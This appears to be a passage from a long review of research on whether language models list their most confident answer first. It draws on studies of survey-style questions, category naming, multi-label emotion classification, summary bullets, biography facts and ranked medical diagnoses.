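Few surveys ask for word associations, which have no right answers. The morning question from ProtoQA is closer to ordinary survey research, and ProtoQA's scoring system takes a ranked list. Boratko and colleagues made this list for their main model, GPT-2, by collecting 300 separate answers to each question and ranking them by frequency. The top answer was therefore the model's most frequent single answer, not the first item in a list it wrote.

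After training on questions from the game show, GPT-2 got 36% of the best possible score with one answer and 54% with ten. Thirty additional people, whose answers Boratko and colleagues ranked in the same way, got 78% and 77%. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these numbers are only of historical interest. Its rise from 36% to 54% does not mean that its later answers matched people better than its first.

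A list with breakfast first and the shower second scores 30 of a possible 43 points, or 70%, with one answer allowed, and 73 of 73, or 100%, with two. The second answer is the better match here. If the second answer were instead one that 20 people gave, the score with two answers would be 50 of 73, or 68%. That is only slightly below the 70% for one answer, although the first answer matches 30 people and the second only 20. The score barely reflects this difference because the best possible total also changes with the number of answers.

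The errors show why a model's favourite answer may differ from people's, even on everyday matters. When asked to name something around the house that is often replaced, people most often said light bulbs. The trained GPT-2 missed this answer, and Boratko and colleagues suggest that people rarely write about changing light bulbs. A model can learn that an activity is common only if its training data reflect that in some way.

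Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, compared whole distributions of answers instead of ranked lists. Their test, Commonsense Frame Completion, has 101 items that leave out part of an everyday situation. One item gives the phrase "putting cheese on the pizza" and asks for the purpose, to which people might reply "to stop being hungry". For each item they collected 100 human answers and grouped those that meant the same thing. They then sampled many answers from each model and measured how far its distribution h was from the human distribution g, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

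D(g‖h) = Σₓ g(x) × log(g(x) / h(x))

The sum runs over the groups of answers, and a score of 0 means the distributions are identical. GPT-4 scored 0.66 on the 46 test items, while another 30 people scored 0.06. A much smaller GPT-2 model trained on ProtoQA scored 0.61, slightly better than GPT-4.

That is less surprising than it seems, because the divergence heavily penalises a model that nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose again that people's shares for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that says A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each has a divergence of 1.28, using natural logarithms. A model that swaps the top two, with 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, has a divergence of 0.10. The second model scores far better even though it gives the most popular answer much less often. We therefore can't tell from GPT-4's divergence whether its top answer was the same as people's.

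Cheng and colleagues also tested ProtoQA's scoring system on deliberately faulty distributions. When they left out some of the right answers, the score for ten answers had a correlation of 0.73 with a careful human evaluation. When they kept all the answers but shuffled how common each was, so that the ranking was wrong, the correlation fell to 0.32. This drop is to be expected, because the score uses the ranking only to select the ten answers. Their own measure had a correlation of 0.79 on the shuffled distributions.

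### One answer from 105 models

The One-Word Census covers more recent models. For 20 of its 96 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with an updated version of the Battig–Montague norms, which records how many people gave each answer first. The people listed as many members of each category as they could, while each model gave only one, so Parikh was comparing people's first answers with models' only answers.

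The models agreed with each other far more than people did. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers, while people's most common first answer made up 36% of theirs. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For example, nearly all the models named oak as their tree, but only 31% of people gave it as their first answer.

Pooling eight answers from each of 105 models mixes the variation within a model with the variation between models. To avoid this, Parikh also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with a full human distribution. The models' top answer then had 75% of their votes, while the top answer among people had 34%. The two top answers matched in only 5 of the 14 categories, but 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one person had given.

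That result fits less well than Rodriguez and colleagues' results with the idea that a model's favourite answer is also people's favourite. The results differ partly because the two studies measure different things. Typicality gives a high score to any response that is well above average for its cue, so a model can score well by naming the second most popular response. Matching the most common human answer is a stricter test. The norms also came from American students around 2004, and tastes and associations may have changed since.

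Some questions have answers that depend on who is replying. Asked to name a country, 66% of the students said the United States, where they lived. The models gave that answer in two of 820 replies and favoured Japan, France and Canada. A model has no home country, so "name a country" is in effect a different question for it, and the mismatch doesn't show how confident it is.

Small changes in wording can matter as much. When the prompt wording was "a gemstone", 30% of the models' answers were diamond and 27% were sapphire. With "a precious stone", the wording of the human norms, 88% were diamond. A researcher who used the first wording for the model and the second for people would find a difference that comes largely from the prompt.

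The census also suggests what models might list after their first answer. When models didn't give the most common answer, they tended to agree on an alternative. For fruit, 77% of their answers other than "apple" were "mango". People said "orange" first 14% of the time, but models said it only 3 times in 828. If a model asked for two fruits wrote "apple" and then "mango", its second answer would match people's answers much less well than its first. That drop would come from the difference between the model's preferences and people's, so it would not measure a drop in the model's confidence. Parikh asked only for single answers, so we don't know whether models do list "mango" second.

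Reasoning makes models' answers more alike. Of the 25 models on which Parikh could turn reasoning off, 22 gave answers that were more common among models when it was on. But agreement between models is a poor measure of agreement with people, as the oranges example shows.

Parikh's tests on open models also suggest that many of the favourite answers were already favourites before the models were trained as assistants. For each category, Parikh took the most common answers among the 105 models, about six on average, and compared the probabilities that a model gave them before that training. In 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the model, the most common answer already had the highest probability, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Training on example conversations then led one of these models, OLMo 3.1 32B, to give the most common answer in 54% of replies, up from 23%. Some of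 that increase came from learning to answer questions at all. But the model ranked the most common answer highest in 68% of categories both before and after, so this training mainly led it to give an existing favourite more often.

### Comparing the answers position by position

None of the studies above scores a model's first, second and third answers to a questionnaire item separately against people's answers. Rodriguez and colleagues have such data for word associations, with about 49,000 responses at each position for each model and temperature, but they scored only the first position. For questionnaires, the nearest evidence comes from texts that several people have labelled, where a researcher can check each label in a model's list.

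The closest comparison comes from Pedrotti and colleagues, who had eight open models list members of each of 187 Italian categories five times and compared the results with people's lists. For the best model, Mistral's 12-billion-parameter NeMo, the top answer matched people's in 25% of categories. The top three answers overlapped by 24%, as did the top five. For Llama 3.1 70B, the overlap was 18% for the top answer, 20% for the top three and 21% for the top five.

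A model's first answer may match people's answers better than its later ones do, even if the overlap is the same for the top one, three and five. The overlap ignores order within the top three or five, so larger groups share a higher proportion of answers by chance. If a person and a model ranked the same 20 dog breeds in unrelated orders, their top choices would agree 5% of the time. Their top threes would share 15% of breeds on average, and their top fives 25%.

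The lists of dog breeds show how much the measured agreement depends on the cut-off. People's top five were Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. NeMo's were German shepherd, golden retriever, beagle, Labrador and Siberian husky. The two lists share three of their top five breeds and one of their top three, but their first answers differ. NeMo therefore fails on dogs by the strictest measure, although its first answer was people's second.

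Pedrotti and colleagues ranked the model's answers by availability, which combines an answer's position with how often it appears across the five lists. An answer that was second in all five lists could therefore rank above one that was first in only one list. This is a sensible way to summarise several lists, but it cannot isolate the effect of the first position. Exact word matching may also have lowered the overlap, for example by treating the singular and plural of a tree's name as different answers.

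Another test, by Pedrotti and colleagues, did not use lists. They took the most and least available human answers for each category and compared the probabilities a model gave them in a sentence such as "a shot glass is a type of glass". When the two answers differed greatly in availability, Llama 3.1 70B gave the more available one the higher probability in 70% of categories. When they differed little, it did so in 59%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. So the model's probabilities followed human availability to some extent, but they would often put two answers of similar availability in the wrong order, and the first two items in a list are often that close.

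Heineman and colleagues compared complete lists of animals from students and from Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. They measured how many single animals, pairs and runs of three in the model's lists also occurred in the students' lists. The model scored 0.036, while the students' lists scored 0.220 when compared with one another. Llama 2 also moved to a different group of animals after 65% of its answers, compared with 45% for the students. When the researchers adjusted the model's probabilities to favour animals that appeared often in the students' lists, its score rose to 0.214. But the adjustment itself supplied the information about popularity that a researcher would hope to get from the model's order.

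## Evidence from label-by-label probabilities

When a model gives a text several labels, researchers can compare each one with the labels that people chose. If the model is open, they can also read the probability of every label each time the model writes one. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) did both with Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*.

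Ma and colleagues used models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in three versions. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the instruct version was trained further to follow instructions. They fine-tuned the third version themselves on labelled texts. Each prompt named the allowed labels, gave ten worked examples and then presented a new text. The model wrote its labels without reasoning first.

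Three of the four datasets require judgement. SemEval consists of English tweets with up to 11 emotions. GoEmotions has 27 emotions, which the researchers merged into seven groups, such as joy, fear and admiration. MFRC consists of Reddit comments with six moral categories, such as care, loyalty and authority. The fourth dataset, Boxes, has definite answers. The model reads about objects being moved between boxes and lists what a box contains.

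At each step, Ma and colleagues converted the model's scores for the first token of every label into probabilities that add up to 1. This shortcut requires every label to start with a different token. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) gives the example of two banking labels, "card_arrived" and "card_declined", which both start with "card". It solves this problem by arranging the labels as a branching tree of tokens and multiplying the probabilities along each branch.

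### What the probabilities looked like

The models often gave nearly all the probability to the label they wrote. On SemEval, the 8-billion-parameter base model most often gave its top label about 40%, but the larger and fine-tuned models usually gave theirs close to 100%. On Boxes, the top label was near 100% at every step. Once the first label was written, the probabilities concentrated just as sharply on a new label, sometimes more so.

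If the probabilities at the first step ranked all the labels by confidence, the label with the second-highest probability should usually come second in the list. Among lists with more than one label, it did not come second in 48.1% to 69.2% on SemEval and 22.2% to 49.8% on GoEmotions, depending on the model. In those cases, it seldom appeared later. Even for the model where it did so most often, it was missing from the rest of the list in 78.4% of these cases on SemEval and 91.3% on GoEmotions. The label that did come second often had a probability close to zero at the first step.

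Larger models ranked the labels somewhat better. When the runner-up appeared anywhere in an MFRC list, it came second about 65% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter instruct model and about 50% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter one.

The runner-up label's probability also barely indicated whether the model would add another label or stop. On MFRC, the base models gave the runner-up more probability when they were about to add a label, as expected, but in most other settings its probability was similar in both cases. On SemEval, some models gave the runner-up more probability when they were about to stop.

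The examples in the prompt had a clearer effect on length. As Ma and colleagues raised the share of examples with several labels, the share of replies with several labels rose roughly in step. Without examples, models may stop too early. *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding* (Choo and Hong, 2026) reports that models often default to a single label even when the task allows several. A reply with only one label is therefore weak evidence that the model rejected the others.

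### The likeliest label first, but no measure of confidence

Ma and colleagues found that models' first labels were correct more often than their second ones. They take this as evidence that models write the most likely label first. They also conclude that the probabilities at a step do not measure the model's confidence in each label, which seems to conflict with their first conclusion.

The two are compatible because a step's probabilities measure how likely each label is to come next, not how likely it is to apply. Suppose someone writes, "My sister won, and she worked so hard for it." A model could be sure that the text expresses both joy and admiration, but the probabilities at the first step can't add up to more than 100%. It might give joy 97% and admiration 2%, then give admiration 96% after writing "joy". The first-step probabilities in this example don't mean that the model doubted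 the admiration or was far surer of the joy.

So the top label at the first step can be a good choice even though the other probabilities provide little information about the remaining labels. This supports treating the first label as a best guess only in the sense that it is the label the model is most likely to write first. The evidence doesn't justify reading the rest of the list as a ranking, or the first label's 97% probability as a 97% chance of being correct.

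The second label also depends on the first through the chain rule, and Ma and colleagues looked for signs of this in the model's attention. When writing later labels on GoEmotions, the 8-billion-parameter base model gave each token of the earlier labels about 2% of its attention on average, compared with 0.24% for each prompt token. The prompt is much longer, so it still received roughly 80% of the attention. Attention shows where a model draws information from, but not how much the first label changed the second.

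### What the fall in accuracy can show

Lower accuracy on the second label may not mean that the model was less confident in it, because many texts have only one correct label. If a model writes two labels for each such text and the first is correct 80% of the time, the second can be correct at most 20% of the time, however confident the model was in it.

An arbitrary order would give both ranks the same accuracy, so the fall would still be evidence that the order is not arbitrary. But we could not interpret the difference between 80% and 20% as a difference in confidence.

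This objection applies less to Ma and colleagues than one might expect. They compared accuracy on a separate set of 200 texts per dataset, all with more than one correct label. The model's first two labels could therefore both be correct, but accuracy still fell from the first to the second.

A weaker version of the problem remains, since writing one correct label leaves fewer to find. Take seven labels, of which two are correct, and suppose the model draws them as in the Plackett–Luce model, with a weight of 0.40 for each correct label and 0.04 for each wrong one. The first label is correct 80% of the time. If it was correct, the second is correct with a probability of 0.40/0.60, or 67%, and if it was wrong, with a probability of 0.80/0.96, or 83%. Overall:

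0.80 × 0.67 + 0.20 × 0.83 = 0.70

Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, even though the model favours the two correct labels equally and orders them at random when it lists both. The fall shows that the model prefers correct labels to wrong ones, but it doesn't show that the model was surer of "joy" than of "admiration" when both applied.

A habit of listing common emotions first would also produce a fall, because common emotions are correct more often. The model could pick up this habit from the ten examples or from its training text.

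### Comparison with annotators

For a better test of confidence, Ma and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label. Three people labelled each MFRC comment, and an average of 3.6 people labelled each GoEmotions text. For a text d with a set of annotators A, the human share of label l is

H(l, d) = number of annotators in A who chose l ÷ number of annotators in A

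These shares need not add up to 1, because one person can choose several labels. The researchers measured the total gap between a model's probability P and the human share, added up over all labels:

L1 = Σₗ |P(l) − H(l, d)|

If two of three annotators choose joy and one chooses optimism, a model that gives joy 1 and everything else 0 has a gap of 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.67. The second measure, negative log likelihood, heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a label that applies. The third, F1, is 1 when the predicted labels are exactly the correct ones and falls when the model misses labels or adds wrong ones.

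The researchers tried several ways of getting a probability for each label:

- The first-step baseline compares each label's score at the first step with the score for "none".
- The written-labels method gives every label in the model's list a probability of almost 1 and every other label almost 0.
- The maximum over steps gives each label the highest probability it reached at any step.
- Separate queries ask about one label at a time, and pairwise queries ask which of two labels fits better.
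- A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the labels from the model's hidden state at the first label.

BERT, a much smaller and older type of model, was trained on the same task for comparison. In the results below for the 70-billion-parameter instruct model, lower is better for the log likelihood and the gap, and higher is better for F1.

| Method | GoEmotions: log likelihood | GoEmotions: gap | GoEmotions: F1 | MFRC: log likelihood | MFRC: gap | MFRC: F1 |
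|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-step baseline | 23.93 | 4.71 | 0.27 | 5.34 | 1.85 | 0.51 |
| Written labels | 24.11 | 1.31 | 0.39 | 19.70 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| Maximum over steps | 4.04 | 1.27 | 0.39 | 2.32 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Separate queries | 3.60 | 1.32 | 0.43 | 2.49 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise queries | 7.62 | 2.64 | 0.41 | 3.55 | 2.11 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 2.81 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
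| Trained BERT | 2.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 3.00 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

The first-step baseline was off by an average of 0.67 for each of the seven GoEmotions labels. Some of that error probably comes from the conversion rather than from the model. The method converts the difference between a label's score and the score for "none" into a probability, which can make a text with one obvious emotion appear to have several. If joy has a score of 10, anger 4 and "none" 1, the ordinary probability of anger at this step is about 0.2%, but the baseline gives it 95% because anger scores 3 points higher than "none".

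Taking the maximum over steps hardly changed the gap or F1 on GoEmotions compared with using the written labels. It helped mainly by avoiding extreme certainty, which reduced the log likelihood penalty from 24.11 to 4.04. Because each written label tends to reach a high probability at its own step, this method gives the first and second labels almost the same probability. It still matched people's judgments much better than the first-step baseline.

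Separate queries let the model give high probabilities to several labels at once. Ma and colleagues asked whether each label was "reasonable", because when two labels both applied, a plain yes-or-no question sometimes led the model to favour the one that fit better. The method did not work well with the smaller model. For the 8-billion-parameter instruct version, the gap on GoEmotions was 3.21 with separate queries and 1.49 with the written labels.

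The linear probe did much better, but it was trained on human labels, so its success shows what information the hidden state contains, not which labels the model would write. Ma and colleagues therefore also trained probes to predict the model's own labels. For the 70-billion-parameter instruct model on GoEmotions, the probe's F1 was 0.86 for all the labels the model wrote but only 0.44 for those after the first. On MFRC, the scores were 0.82 and 0.55. They conclude that the hidden state at the first label predicts later labels poorly.

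The SemEval results fit that conclusion less well. F1 fell only from 0.84 to 0.76, so the hidden state at the first label contained a good deal of information about later labels. Tweets in SemEval often have several emotions, which gives a probe more second labels to learn from. The poor results on the other two datasets may therefore partly reflect too few examples. A model may encode a second label while it writes the first, even if that second label's probability at that step is close to zero.

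### Scoring all the labels together

Later work tries to score each label separately, regardless of its position in the list. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) adds up the probabilities of all the lists that contain a label. Suppose a model lists joy first 90% of the time and admiration first 10% of the time. After joy it adds admiration in 80% of cases, and after admiration it adds joy in 90%. Joy then appears in 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 99% of lists, and admiration in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. Joy was nine times as probable as admiration at the first step, but the model includes both in most of its lists.

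There are too many possible lists to check them all, so Praharaj and Kasundra followed only the more probable continuations. They tested the method on about 2,300 artificial texts, each written to break several content rules. They measured the chance that a text that a label applies to scores higher for that label than a text it does not apply to. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this chance was 0.876 when the score was the label's probability at the step where the model wrote it, and 0.934 when they added up the label's probability over lists. For LLaMA Guard 3, a model built to detect harmful content, it rose from 0.777 to 0.906.

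They also tried multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens up to and including the label. This product can only shrink as the list grows, so it penalizes later labels. It scored 0.777 for LLaMA Guard 3 and 0.874 for Llama 3.1, no better than the probability at the label's own step. But the penalty is tiny if every probability is near 1, so this is only a weak test of whether position adds information.

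In *Koa-decision*, Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026) give every label its own special token and read all the labels' probabilities in a single step, so the model never writes a list. For tasks with several labels, they train the model to spread its probability over all the labels that apply, citing Ma and colleagues' results as a reason. The single step removes the effect of earlier labels, but the probabilities still add up to 1. As with the headache drugs, a low probability can therefore mean that several labels fit rather than that the model is unsure. Dai and colleagues do not describe how they set the training targets or choose the final labels, and they report accuracy only for tasks with one correct label.

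Asking about all the labels at once can also create its own position effect. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, gave diffusion models a text and an alphabetical list of labels, with a blank for a yes or no beside each one. The first blank came out as "yes" for 99.4% of GoEmotions texts and for all the texts in Reuters, a collection of news stories, because of its label's place in the alphabet rather than the content of the text. When Kumar used a separate prompt for each label, this effect disappeared, and the average F1 across the Reuters labels rose from 10.9 to 38.2 out of 100.

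None of these later studies repeats the step-by-step comparison of first and second labels on a newer general-purpose model. Ma and colleagues note that other model families may behave differently from Llama. Researchers could repeat their work on newer open models, but not on GPT-6 Astra, because developers can't read its token probabilities.

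## Accuracy by position in lists that can be checked

Ma and colleagues could check most of their labels only against people's judgements. Summaries, biographies and diagnoses can be right or wrong, so researchers can compare accuracy at each position more directly.

### Bullet points in summaries

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, had five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B) summarise sets of documents as bullet points. Each set contained two to ten news articles or conversations. The prompt was to include everything in the set about one subtopic, with no specified order or number of bullets. This makes the task similar to an open survey question, because the order and length of the list are left to the model.

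The documents were artificial, and their creators had written them around known pieces of information, so Belem and colleagues knew what a complete summary should contain. They had GPT-4o mini judge whether each bullet covered one of these pieces and whether the piece covered the bullet. They kept the worse of the two verdicts but counted partial coverage as correct.

Early bullets were more likely to be correct than late ones, for all five models and for both small and large sets of documents. But the pattern reversed within the top three positions, where accuracy was lower at the start. Belem and colleagues read the summaries and found that models often began with an opening remark or a broad statement. On a company's layoffs, for example, a model might open with "The company has made major changes to its workforce," which may well be true but doesn't report any particular fact from the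 documents. GPT-4o and Gemini also tended to end with one or two general conclusions.

The first bullet was therefore not the most reliable, but it had some value. When Belem and colleagues deleted the first few bullets, the summaries missed significantly more of the reference information. Keeping only the first five bullets worked slightly better. For GPT-4o's summaries of two news articles, this raised F1 by 2.5 points, although coverage of the reference information fell by 4.7 points.

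Belem and colleagues inspected over 700 bullets by hand and found that the incorrect ones were mainly too general, repetitive or off the subtopic, rather than false. In the news summaries, invented information accounted for at most 9% of any model's errors. Later bullets were therefore less accurate mostly because they did not fit the request.

Models may also have run out of relevant things to report. Each set of two conversations contained only two relevant pieces of information, and models tended to write too many bullets for such small sets. Once a model has reported both pieces, any further bullets are bound to be wrong, however confident the model is in them, just as any extra labels are wrong for a text with only one correct label.

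Differences in length can also make average accuracy fall with position, because only longer summaries have later bullets. Suppose half of the summaries have three bullets, each correct 80% of the time, and the other half have six, each correct 50% of the time. Average accuracy is then 65% at positions 1 to 3 and 50% at positions 4 to 6, even though position makes no difference within any summary. Belem and colleagues averaged over summaries of different lengths, so this could explain part of their result.

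### Facts in longer texts

Belem and colleagues note that their main result agrees with earlier work by Min and colleagues (2023), who found more errors among the facts that came later in a text. Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, a method that splits a text, such as a biography, into single facts and checks each one against Wikipedia.

FActScore may exaggerate this pattern. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that it checks every fact against a single Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejects the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because this appears on the film's page, not Flaherty's. If such side details tend to come late in a biography, FActScore will overcount late errors. It agreed with human checkers on 70% of facts, compared with 89% for Zhao and colleagues'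 own method, which also searches the web.

Accuracy still fell with the better method. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people, using greedy decoding. It got 97.1% of facts right in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and an average of 90.8% across everything after the first. Most of the fall therefore came immediately after the first sentence. Differences in the biographies' length can't explain that drop, since practically every biography has a second sentence.

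Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to draw on less reliable knowledge. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, and the amount of earlier text made no difference by itself. Errors were also only weakly correlated, at about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and close to zero between facts further apart.

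Requests for longer biographies had a similar effect. Biographies of 100 words were about 94.5% accurate, and those of 500 words were about 90.5% accurate. If facts were spread evenly and the first 100 words of a 500-word biography were as accurate as a 100-word biography, the other 400 words would be about 89.5% accurate.

This is good evidence that early facts are more reliable, but it doesn't show that the model put them first because it was surer of them. Biographies usually open with a person's occupation and date of birth, which are also among the best-documented facts about most people. A model that followed this convention regardless of how sure it was would produce the same fall in accuracy.

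*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) also reports that unsupported statements concentrate in the last part of long summaries. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found contradictions in long stories mostly in later sections, but it always counts the later of two conflicting passages as the error. This scoring rule would place errors late even if the model's error rate were constant throughout the story.

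By contrast, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) more recently found that the share of false claims did not rise systematically towards the end of an answer. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, they had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions about obscure topics, split the answers into single claims and used a larger Llama model to check them. They grouped the answers by length and converted each claim's position to a scale from 0 to 1.

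Grouping answers by length largely prevents long, error-prone answers from dominating the late positions. However, this was a side result in a study of fact-checking methods, and the published graphs cover only answers with up to 12 claims. The researchers also removed about a fifth of the claims from this dataset, including those that didn't name their subject, such as "He rose to international fame". Such claims are probably more common later in a text, so the remaining late claims may not be typical.

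The choice of topics may explain why the results differ. GPT-4o could open most of its biographies with well-known facts. A small model writing about something that has no Wikipedia page may have no such facts to start with, so its first claim would be as doubtful as its last. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the advantage of the first position depends on how much the model has learned about the subject.

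Accuracy can also fall later in a list when the task fixes the order. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) gave more than 50 models tasks with exactly one correct output, such as multiplying two matrices and writing out the result row by row. They found that longer preceding output made later parts less accurate, up to a limit. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that earlier text had no effect by itself, perhaps because calculation and recall place different demands on a model. Length probably matters little in a list of three short survey answers.

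### Ranked lists of diagnoses

Medicine provides many lists in which only one answer is correct. A differential diagnosis is a list of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms, and researchers often measure how many of a model's lists include the correct one. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis comes first, and top-5 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first five. If top-1 accuracy is 50% and top-5 accuracy is 75%, the correct diagnosis is ranked second to fifth in 25% of cases.

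The prompts for these lists usually ask the model to rank its answers by likelihood. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, for example, Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025) told models to give at least ten diagnoses "ranked from most to least likely". The results may therefore not apply to free lists, where the prompt doesn't specify an order.

*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) reports counts for 392 published cases. The lists date from 2023 and have up to ten diagnoses each. GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 214 cases and included it somewhere in the list in 340. Ranks 2 to 10 therefore added 126 cases, or 32 percentage points, an average of 14 cases per rank.

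The review *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks* describes a study by Tomo and colleagues that allows a comparison with human specialists in diseases of the mouth and jaw. The last column of the table shows how often the right diagnosis came first in the lists that included it.

| Lists | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis anywhere | Added by later ranks | First, if included |
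|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, case reports | 54.6% | 86.7% | 32.1 points | 63% |
| Bard, case reports | 31.4% | 68.6% | 37.2 points | 46% |
| LLaMA2, case reports | 23.0% | 54.6% | 31.6 points | 42% |
| ChatGPT-4, mouth and jaw | 61.8% | 80.2% | 18.4 points | 77% |
| Specialists, mouth and jaw | 82.3% | 86.6% | 4.4 points | 95% |

If the models had put ten diagnoses in an arbitrary order, the right one would have come first in only 10% of the lists that included it. Even LLaMA2 did much better than that, so the order contained information about which diagnosis was correct. The specialists included the right diagnosis only slightly more often than ChatGPT-4 but were far better at putting it first, so finding the right answer and ranking it first are partly separate skills. In another study mentioned in the same review, specialists had higher top-1 accuracy than a model that reasoned step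 by step, while the model had higher top-3 accuracy.

GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in 178 of the 392 cases, but the right one appeared lower in its list in 126 of these (71%). For LLaMA2, the right diagnosis appeared lower in the list in 41% of the cases where its first was wrong.

Hirosawa and colleagues also tested whether probabilities from a small Qwen model could pick out the right diagnosis. They used the model to calculate each diagnosis's perplexity, which measures how predictable its wording is after the case description. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a diagnosis of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Among the 340 GPT-4 lists that included the right diagnosis, that diagnosis had the lowest perplexity in only 24%, whereas GPT-4 had put it first in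 63%. GPT-4's order was therefore a much better guide to the right diagnosis than perplexity, at least when a small model is used to calculate it.

Newer systems put the right diagnosis first more often, especially when they have more information. *RareLens* (2026) describes a system for rare diseases that produces one ranked list from a patient's history and another after test results arrive. In a test on 8,567 cases, the right diagnosis was in the top five 79.6% of the time at the first visit and 96.1% at the follow-up. Each list scores 1 if the right diagnosis is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and so on. The average score, called the mean reciprocal rank, was 0.710 at the first visit and 0.915 at the follow-up.

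These figures are enough to estimate the top-1 accuracy p, assuming that the lists stop at five. The later ranks then contain the right diagnosis in 0.796 − p of the first-visit cases, and each of these earns between 1/5 and 1/2 of a point:

p + (0.796 − p)/5 ≤ 0.710 ≤ p + (0.796 − p)/2

So the top-1 accuracy, p, is between 62% and 69%, and ranks 2 to 5 add 11 to 17 points. The same calculation for the follow-up gives a top-1 accuracy between 87% and 90%, with ranks 2 to 5 adding 6 to 9 points. The right diagnosis was listed first more often as the evidence improved, as it should be if the order reflects likelihood.

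Dinc and colleagues found a similar improvement in 50 complex cases. Once the models had all the test results, the best top-1 accuracy was 76%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. Counting the top five diagnoses instead of only the first significantly improved accuracy at every stage. Extending the list from five to ten did not significantly improve it further, but 50 cases could easily be too few to detect a small benefit. For example, a rise from 45 correct lists to 49 would not be statistically significant in a standard chi-square test. In common cases, later diagnoses could add little, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first diagnosis was right in all 40 cases once it had basic test results.

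*MedClarify* (2026) also limits its lists to five diagnoses, citing earlier work in which longer lists brought only marginal gains. Its prompt asks for a confidence score with each diagnosis.

Some published scores give no information about order. Top-5 accuracy alone, as in *H-DDx* (2025), counts a correct answer equally at any of the five positions. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) takes rank 1 from a separate field for the main diagnosis and the other ranks from a list of alternatives, so its rank 1 is the answer to a separate question rather than just the first item in a list.

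Subtracting top-1 accuracy from top-5 accuracy also works only when both scores come from the same cases. The review *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* found 19 studies that reported top-1 accuracy but only 7 that reported top-5 accuracy. If the studies with top-5 scores used easier cases, subtracting the average top-1 score from the average top-5 score would overstate what the later ranks add.

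### Lists that follow the order of their examples

The prompt can determine which answer a model lists first, even when each answer can be checked. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023), in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, tested this with factual questions that have several correct answers. Each prompt included five similar questions with complete lists of answers, and only the order of the answers in those lists changed. They mostly used Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

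In one version, Lee and colleagues sorted the answers by the strength of the model's knowledge, strongest first. They judged this strength by perplexity or by the order in which greedy decoding would choose among the correct answers. In other versions, they reversed this order, shuffled the answers or sorted them alphabetically.

Putting well-known answers first helped slightly. On QUEST's test set, where questions often have ten or more answers, F1 rose from 19.9 with shuffled examples to 20.6, mainly because the model found more of the correct answers. On AmbigQA, where most questions have only two or three answers, the gain was not statistically significant.

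Alphabetical examples led the model to write about 1.5 more answers per question than shuffled ones, but this didn't reliably improve the results. In one set of QUEST questions, the share of answers that were correct fell from 23.9% to 20.5%. The model also copied the alphabetical order, with 94% of neighbouring answers in sequence on average, so the first answer in such a list is there because of its spelling.

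When the examples were shuffled, the first answer in a neighbouring pair was the one the model had learned better 60% to 66% of the time by the greedy measure, and 52% to 66% by perplexity. When the examples put the least well learned answers first, the figure was still around 55%. This supports the idea that models tend to start with the answers they have learned best. But 60% is not far above the 50% expected from an arbitrary order, so the order of any two neighbouring answers is weak evidence about which the model has learned better. The greedy measure also uses the same kind of probabilities that generate the list, which makes some agreement likely.

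Conventions such as listing cities from largest to smallest can also put the safest answers first, so accuracy can fall from the first answer to the last while the model's confidence stays the same. Suppose a model gives each of its three answers a 95% chance of being correct, and they turn out to be correct 97%, 92% and 85% of the time, in that order. The model is then overconfident about its third answer.

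## Whether rank agrees with other measures of confidence

If a model listed its answers in order of confidence, the first would usually have the highest stated probability. It would also usually be the most frequent reply when a researcher repeatedly asks for a single answer, and the answer with the highest score computed from the model's hidden states. But these measures can disagree, so the first answer may match one and not the others.

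### Guesses with a probability attached

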